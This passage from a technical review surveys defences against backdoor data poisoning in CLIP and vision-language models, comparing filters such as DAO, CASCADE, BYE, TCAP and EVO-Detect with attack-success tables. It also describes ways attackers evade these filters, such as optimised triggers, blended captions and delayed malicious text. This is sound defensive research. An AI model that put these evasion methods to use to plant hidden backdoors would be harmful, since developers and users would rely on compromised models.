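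At low poisoning rates, a batch rarely contains more than a few patched images. Training has moved them to an unusual part of the embedding space, so their nearest neighbours are mostly clean images that lie far away. Write d(q) for the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually 16. A simple outlier score is

S(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q)/d(o)

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o. If a patched image has d = 0.9 and each of its neighbours has d = 0.5, the score is 1.8. A clean image in a crowded region scores about 1. The main method, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points grows with distance around that neighbour.

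The table gives DAO's AUROC for two image encoders. The last column gives the ASR on ResNet-50 before and after the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of pairs and retrained.

| Family | Attack | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | ASR, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Patch, false captions | 0.999 | 0.953 | 100.0 to 0.0 |
| Fixed | Patch, true captions | 0.971 | 0.708 | 95.0 to 0.0 |
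| Fixed | Faint overlay | 0.999 | 0.845 | 75.9 to 0.6 |
| Fixed | Sine wave | 0.997 | 0.961 | 67.3 to 0.2 |
| Content-aware | Photo filter | 0.996 | 0.968 | 78.7 to 9.6 |
| Content-aware | WaNet | 0.999 | 0.956 | 83.8 to 0.5 |
| Model-optimised | BLTO | 0.999 | 0.943 | 98.3, not retested |
| No trigger | TDPA | 1.000 | 0.982 | 100.0 to 0.0 |

The targeted data poisoning attack (TDPA) makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. It has no trigger, so it doesn't belong to any of the three families. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 100% against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

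On ResNet-50, the type of trigger made little difference. The patch with true captions was the hardest to detect, because real bananas in the pictures make the embeddings less unusual. BLTO, which optimises a generator to make its triggers, was as easy to detect as a patch. But it was the only optimised trigger tested, and the researchers didn't report whether filtering removed it.

Detection was weaker on ViT-B/16, but a developer can filter with a ResNet-50 and train any encoder on the remaining data. Filtering reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch experiment. Scoring took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but the developer also has to train the first model, which takes roughly 100 GPU-hours, and then train again on the filtered data.

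Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 raises many false alarms when poisoned pairs are rare. DAO had to flag 0.28% of the clean images to catch 95% of the patched ones. With about 230 poisoned pairs in 2.3 million, it would flag roughly 6,400 clean pairs along with 218 poisoned ones. Removing those clean pairs does the developer little harm, since many outliers in web data, such as placeholders for deleted images, are useless anyway. But the false alarms would make it hard to identify the attacker's pairs.

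### Does tight clustering give optimised triggers away?

Liang and colleagues tested DAO on their own attacks. It detected 78.3% of the poisoned pairs for the plain patch, 93.3% for WaNet, 72.8% for BadCLIP and 68.4% for BadCLIP++. They don't report how many clean pairs it flagged, so these rates can't be compared with the AUROCs above. A stricter threshold might have caught nearly all the poisoned pairs.

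At the threshold they used, the filter would leave about 474 of the 1,500 BadCLIP++ pairs and about 325 plain-patch pairs in the data. Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned pairs to backdoor a CLIP model trained on three million pairs, so a developer would still have reason to worry in both cases.

BadCLIP++ packs triggered images closely together, but DAO can't detect this cluster at low poisoning rates. The DAO score depends on an image's 16 nearest neighbours (64 in the test by Liang and colleagues). A batch of 2,048 pairs with 0.3% poisoned contains about six poisoned images, so most of those neighbours must be clean. The score therefore mainly reflects how far triggered images are from clean ones, and an optimised trigger reduces that distance by moving them towards real bananas.

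This would explain why DAO did slightly worse on BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ than on the patch. But the disguise is incomplete, since images with BadCLIP's trigger formed their own cluster in plots by Sun and colleagues instead of merging with the target class.

Clustering helps the attacker only when much more of the data is poisoned. With a plain patch and 10% of the data poisoned, a batch has about 205 patched images, which are one another's neighbours and so no longer look isolated. DAO's AUROC fell to 0.649, and raising k to 256 restored it to almost 1. At 5%, the AUROC was still 0.997 with k at 16, which is better than this explanation would lead us to expect, since a batch still has about 102 patched images.

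Huang and colleagues also tested detection against an attacker who controls training and penalises high outlier scores for poisoned images, and detection improved slightly. They argue that the attacker can make an image look normal among one set of neighbours but not among all the random sets a defender might draw.

Another filter, PSBD, which measures how much a model's predictions change under random disturbance, gave the most extreme result for BadCLIP++. It caught only 0.3% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 50.4% of the clean ones. Random flagging would have caught about half of the poisoned pairs, so they must differ from clean pairs in the opposite direction from the one PSBD is designed to detect. Reversing the test wouldn't work in general, because PSBD caught 94.2% of the plain-patch pairs without reversal.

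### Detecting the captions instead

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published CASCADE, a filter that relies heavily on captions. It starts with a clean, pretrained CLIP and a captioning model that turns an image embedding x into the text embedding t̂ of a plausible caption. For the actual caption t, CASCADE computes

Δ = | cos(x, t̂) − cos(x, t) |

A large Δ means that the actual caption fits the image much worse than a generated one. CASCADE accepts pairs that clearly belong to the low-Δ group as clean and takes the 100 pairs with the highest Δ as examples of poison.

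The second stage deals with everything in between. It gives each caption a score α, which is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the 100 suspicious captions. Captions about the same target tend to be similar, so poisoned ones should have a low α. CASCADE then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among reference cases:

p = (1 + number of reference captions with a score of at least α) / 101

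If only three reference captions score that high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean.

The method guarantees that no more than 5% of poisoned pairs will pass this test on average, provided that they and the reference captions are like random draws from the same group. The reference captions aren't random draws, because CASCADE picks the most mismatched pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage accepted. Even 5% may be too many, since it would be 125 pairs in a set of 500,000 with 0.5% poisoned. CASCADE did better than this in the tests on five fixed, content-aware and other standard triggers, catching at least 98% of poisoned pairs.

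The table compares CASCADE with DAO and InverTune in the same study. The middle columns give the percentage of clean pairs that each filter has to flag to catch every poisoned pair.

| Family | Attack | Clean pairs flagged, DAO | Clean pairs flagged, CASCADE | ASR after DAO | ASR after InverTune | ASR after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Plain patch | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
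| Fixed | Faint overlay | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fixed | Sine wave | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Content-aware | WaNet | 7.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Content-aware | SSBA | 8.1 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Model-optimised | BadCLIP | 8.7 | 15.4 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Some of the DAO figures can't be right. A filter that catches every poisoned pair while flagging 3.3% of the clean ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.967, but the paper reports 0.845 for the overlay. The comparison with DAO is therefore less reliable than it appears.

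CASCADE's results for the fixed and content-aware triggers are almost identical, which makes sense because those attacks all use stock captions about the target and the second stage does not use the image. BadCLIP instead uses varied, genuine captions about bananas, and it also defeats the first stage. When Chen and colleagues used that stage alone, the ASR after retraining was 89.3% for BadCLIP and zero for the other attacks in the table. The optimised patch apparently makes an image resemble a banana even to a clean CLIP, so the false caption seems to match the image.

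Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against both stages of CASCADE, using a trigger optimised towards the target's captions and a separately written description for each poisoned pair. CASCADE's AUROC fell from an average of 0.987 to 0.939, and it had to flag 11.4% of clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. Chen and colleagues did not test BadCLIP++, whose blended captions still describe most of the original picture. Those captions would probably be less similar to one another than captions written only about bananas, and so harder for the second stage to recognise.

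## Detecting triggers in models that generate text

Defences that try every possible answer, such as TIJO, don't work on a VLM's open-ended output. The attacker's text may also be just one sentence in an otherwise correct answer. If the trigger is in the prompt, a defence that examines only images can't detect it. Prodhan and colleagues expect defences designed for one modality to be less effective when a trigger enters through one modality and takes effect through another.

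Some older defences work on VLMs after adaptation. *Phantasia* adapts STRIP by measuring how much the predictability of the generated text varies across five altered copies of the image. This separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for AnyDoor and Shadowcast. ONION-R, which deletes suspicious words from the answer, cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. Both methods depend on the attacker using a fixed phrase, and ONION-R works only if that phrase also fits badly with the surrounding text.

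Cleaning the image is less effective than changing how the model attends to it. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B with a patch. On one set of questions about images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% after blurring and 80.5% after ZIP, which reconstructs the image. When they forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, although the patch was still there. They had poisoned half of the training examples, so the backdoor may have been unusually strong.

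### BYE and attention to a patch

Attention is the set of weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, used these weights to build BYE, a filter for fine-tuning data. BYE measures how widely the first token of the answer spreads its attention over the image. If aₜ is the share of attention on image token t, the entropy is

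H = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of log 576, or about 6.36. If four tokens covering a small patch share all of it equally, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

A patch can produce this drop because the poisoned examples all have the same answer, so the model only has to detect the patch to answer correctly on them. Rong and colleagues call the resulting concentration of attention on the patch "attention collapse".

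In BYE, the defender first fine-tunes the model on the untrusted data and measures the entropy for every training example. The defender then selects the layers where the entropies form two well-separated groups, averages each example's entropy over those layers, and removes the examples in the low-entropy group. Finally, the defender fine-tunes again on the remaining examples.

In the main tests, the trigger was a black square in the centre of 10% of the images. BYE removed between 80.3% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples (recall) on four datasets and two models. At least 92.4% of the examples it removed were poisoned (precision). After retraining, the ASR was at most 1.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 6.9% and 12.4% for InternVL2.5.

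The ASR didn't closely follow the number of missed examples. On Flickr30k, BYE missed about 197 of 1,000 poisoned examples for LLaVA, yet the ASR was only 1.4%. This is consistent with *BackdoorVLM*, where 200 patched examples were too few to plant a backdoor. On a set of satellite images, BYE missed only about two poisoned examples for InternVL, but the ASR was 7.2%, which is hard to explain.

BYE also detected at least 88.6% of poisoned examples when the patch changed position, had a checkerboard texture or appeared in several places at once. All of these triggers were still local patches.

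### TCAP and triggers spread across the image

If a trigger covers the whole image, the model can detect it from many tokens and has no need to concentrate its attention. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, make this argument with a simplified model in which all image attention goes to the trigger. If the image receives a total share α of the attention and the trigger covers n tokens, the entropy is at most

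α log(n/α)

With α = 0.4, the entropy can be at most about 0.92 for a trigger that covers four tokens and 2.91 for one that covers all 576. The larger trigger doesn't force the entropy down, but the entropy may still be low.

In practice, an overlay sometimes raised the entropy, so BYE removed clean examples and kept poisoned ones. When Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-NeXT on the remaining science questions, its clean accuracy was 0% and the attack success rate was 100%.

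The TCAP filter measures how the first token of the answer divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. The system part includes the fixed markers that structure a conversation. For example, one attention head might normally give these parts 60%, 25% and 15% of its attention, but 20%, 65% and 15% when a trigger is present. TCAP can detect that shift even if the attention within the image is evenly spread, because it ignores where in the image the attention falls.

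A few attention heads in the later layers shifted focus from the instructions to the image, while others did the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group helps the backdoor bypass safety instructions. That seems doubtful as a general explanation, because the attacker's output in these tests was just "Backdoor Attack!" and the system prompts mostly specified the answer's format.

TCAP uses only the share of attention given to the system part, because that part is the same for every example. For each head in the last eight layers, it checks whether a small group of examples has unusual values. It then selects the ten heads with the clearest separation and combines their votes, giving more weight to heads that seem reliable. Like BYE, it needs no clean data.

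The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent, on science questions with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | BYE, InternVL2.5 | BYE, LLaVA-NeXT | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, InternVL2.5 | TCAP, LLaVA-NeXT | TCAP, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.4 |
| Faint overlay | 0.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Sine wave | 9.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
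| WaNet's warp | 4.0 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 99.2 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| Frequency change | 9.6 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |

BYE failed on every spread-out trigger, as expected. It also failed on the patch for two of the three models, so attention collapse isn't a reliable sign of even a patch trigger. On Qwen3-VL, BYE caught 99.9% of the patched examples but, judging by the reported precision, also removed about 65% of the clean ones. TCAP removed about 0.3% of the clean examples in the same test.

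BYE cannot directly detect a trigger in the prompt, because it measures only attention to the image. TCAP found every example with the prefix "Hello!" on all three models. For *Hidden Killer*'s rewritten sentences, TCAP's F1 score was between 87.6% and 99.9%. The attack success rate after retraining was 23.9% on InternVL2.5, 6.8% on LLaVA-NeXT and 0% on Qwen3-VL.

TCAP's results depend heavily on its settings. On LLaVA-NeXT, using six heads instead of ten cut F1 for the sine wave from 89.7% to 1.4%, and searching all layers cut it to 13.7%. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell that a setting is wrong. The lowest poisoning rate Liu and colleagues tested was 5%, where F1 for the sine wave fell to 81.8%, but *BackdoorVLM* needed a rate of only about 1% to plant a backdoor with a rare word.

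### EVO-Detect and the first five tokens

BYE and TCAP both examine only the first token of the answer. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced EVO-Detect in *Beyond Static Cues*, and it follows the first five tokens. It also filters fine-tuning data, using two sets of signals that they call "attention flow" and "logits flow".

EVO-Detect measures attention flow in the model's final layer. At each step, it records the share of attention on the image, the entropy of the attention, and how similar the attention is to the previous step's.

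The logits flow tests how much the next token depends on each part of the input. The model predicts the token from the full input, from the text alone and from the image alone. Let d_text be the distance between the full and text-only predictions, and d_image the distance between the full and image-only predictions. The gap is

g = d_image − d_text

Suppose a patch in the image makes the model start its answer with "Backdoor". When the model is given only the image, the patch is still there, so the prediction hardly changes and d_image is 0.05. Without the image, the model answers normally and d_text is 0.6. The gap, d_image − d_text, is −0.55. If the trigger were a word in the prompt instead, the gap would be positive.

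A trigger that needs both an image and a word is harder, because removing either one restores a normal answer. Both distances are then large, and the gap may be close to zero. For these attacks, EVO-Detect also calculates

d_text + d_image − d(text-only, image-only)

where the last term is the distance between the two partial predictions. The result is high if both differ from the full prediction but resemble each other.

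EVO-Detect compares each signal with its typical course on 64 clean examples. Unusual but harmless inputs, such as noisy photographs, can also differ from that course, so the method uses a set of them as controls. A signal adds to an example's score only if it is higher than in 90% of the controls. Without these comparisons, average F1 in one test fell from 88.9% to 68.2%.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on science questions after filtering and retraining. The two parts of the trigger were optimised jointly, and Huang, Xie and colleagues trained the model to behave normally when the input contained only one part.

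| Trigger | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, Qwen3-VL | EVO-Detect, Qwen3-VL | EVO-Detect, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 41.8 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Faint overlay | 45.6 | 56.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| WaNet's warp | 30.0 | 81.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Added phrase | 68.2 | 21.4 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Rewritten sentence | 74.2 | 97.8 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| Image and text together | 63.1 | 84.6 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

Triggers that involved text were harder to remove than triggers in the image alone. The average attack success rate over four datasets and both models was 3.3%, so the science questions were an unusually difficult case. Average clean performance was nearly unchanged (74.4 against 74.9), although clean performance with the warp trigger on Qwen3-VL fell from 89.8% to 80.0%.

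The figures for the older methods are less reliable. With a patch trigger on InternVL2.5 and the same science questions, Huang, Xie and colleagues measured an ASR of 83.5% after applying BYE, while Rong and colleagues had measured 9.0%. TCAP's F1 for rewritten sentences on Qwen3-VL was 4.2% in Huang, Xie and colleagues' tests and 99.9% in its own paper, which used a different dataset. TCAP's sensitivity to its settings may explain part of that difference.

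Huang, Xie and colleagues report F1 instead of a false-alarm rate. For rewritten sentences, F1 was 77.2% on Qwen3-VL, which means only that at least 63% of the removed examples were poisoned. They also set the threshold so that about 10% of the controls exceed it. Ordinary clean examples should exceed it less often, because the controls are deliberately unusual.

An attacker can partly evade the method by delaying the malicious text. With a two-part trigger and a delay of seven tokens, the ASR after filtering was 43.3%. When the method followed 12 tokens instead of five, the ASR fell to 3.3%, but F1 was still only 71.9%. A longer delay might require a longer window, and many VLM attacks add their sentence at the end of a normal answer. Delayed text could affect BYE and TCAP more, since they stop after one token.

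EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP. Checking 10,000 examples would take about 11 hours on the same hardware.

### Training on two views of each image

Fang and colleagues try to stop the backdoor from forming, so the defender doesn't have to identify the poisoned examples. During fine-tuning, they give the model two views of each image with the same prompt. One view is the original, and the other has a random area, between 1% and 5% of the image, masked, shuffled or replaced with noise.

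The idea is that a triggered image should give the same answer in both views, because the random change usually leaves enough of the trigger intact. An ordinary image should allow more variation, so a caption might change from "a dog on a sofa" to "a dog lying on a couch". The defence therefore penalises predictions that are too similar across the views. With p and p′ as the model's next-token probabilities for the two views, the training loss is

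L = L_task + λ₁‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² + λ₂cos(p, p′) + λ₃max(0, H₀ − H)

The second term keeps the model's internal features φ similar, so that the model relies less on any small area. The third pushes the predictions apart. The last penalises overconfident predictions, meaning those whose entropy H falls below a chosen level H₀.

The assumption about ordinary images is questionable. Masking 3% of a photograph will often leave the correct caption unchanged, and in training the model predicts each word given the correct earlier words. Predictions for clean examples can therefore also be very similar in both views, and the penalty applies to them too.

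This may contribute to the loss of quality on clean images. CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k. Training also takes about twice as much computation, though running the finished model takes no more than before.

With 5% of the data poisoned, the defence weakened all six triggers tested but removed none of them. On OpenFlamingo, besides the results given earlier, the ASR fell from 98.9% to 38.7% for a low-frequency trigger and to 30.7% for the dual-key trigger. On Otter and BLIP-2, the remaining ASR ranged from 30.6% to 60.4%. On all three models, the overlay was the hardest to suppress and the generator that makes a separate pattern for each image was the easiest. Fang and colleagues name both as difficult cases for their method, but their results for the generator don't fit that description.

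They call the penalty on similar predictions the core of the method, but the features term lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more in a test with the plain patch. That term alone cut the ASR from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the penalty brought it to 53.7%, and then adding the entropy term brought it to 48.7%. Training on the altered images without any extra loss would show how much of the reduction comes from the alterations.

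### Checking inputs and finished models

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, so Zhang and colleagues designed CleanSight to check each input as it arrives. It compares the model's attention to the image with its attention to the prompt in three middle layers. If the ratio is unusual for clean inputs, CleanSight blocks the image tokens that receive too much attention.

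In the main tests, this defence reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for a patch, an overlay, hidden noise, a warp, TrojVLM and VLOOD. Clean performance changed little in most tests. The defender needs about 200 clean examples and sets the threshold so that about 1% of them exceed it. All six triggers were in the image. A trigger word might also change the ratio, but blocking parts of the image wouldn't remove the word.

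*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the model itself, using only clean images. It measures how the model spreads attention across 200 images in the first layer of its language model, then compares the result with that of the developer's official version. The method flagged 97.3% of 96 backdoored models and none of 96 clean models fine-tuned in the same way. It caught every model with VL-Trojan's optimised trigger, but VL-Trojan may be an easy case, because a much older method also caught them all. Detection was weaker for Shadowcast at very low poisoning rates, where the attack itself also worked less often.

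### What each defender needs

| Defence | Training data | Access to the model | Trusted examples | Trigger families tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYE | Yes | Attention weights | None | Fixed patches only |
| TCAP | Yes | Attention weights | None | Fixed and content-aware, in images and text |
| EVO-Detect | Yes | Attention weights and token probabilities | 64 clean examples and a control set | Fixed and content-aware, plus one optimised pair |
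| Two-view training | Yes | Control of training | None | All three, in images |
| CleanSight | No | Attention weights, with the ability to change them | About 200 | Fixed and content-aware, in images |
| EntropyScan | No | Weights, plus an official clean version | 200 images | Fixed and model-optimised |

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data could use any of the first four methods. BYE, TCAP and EVO-Detect require it to train twice, first on the suspect data and then on the filtered data. Someone who downloads a finished model could use CleanSight or EntropyScan. A customer who can only send inputs and read answers could use neither, but could still run ONION-R on the answers, with a separate language model to score the words.

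Optimised triggers are the least tested. BYE, TCAP and CleanSight were not tested on any of them, and none of the six defences was tested on MTAttack or the programmable backdoor. The tests of text triggers also leave out ordinary words such as "flower".
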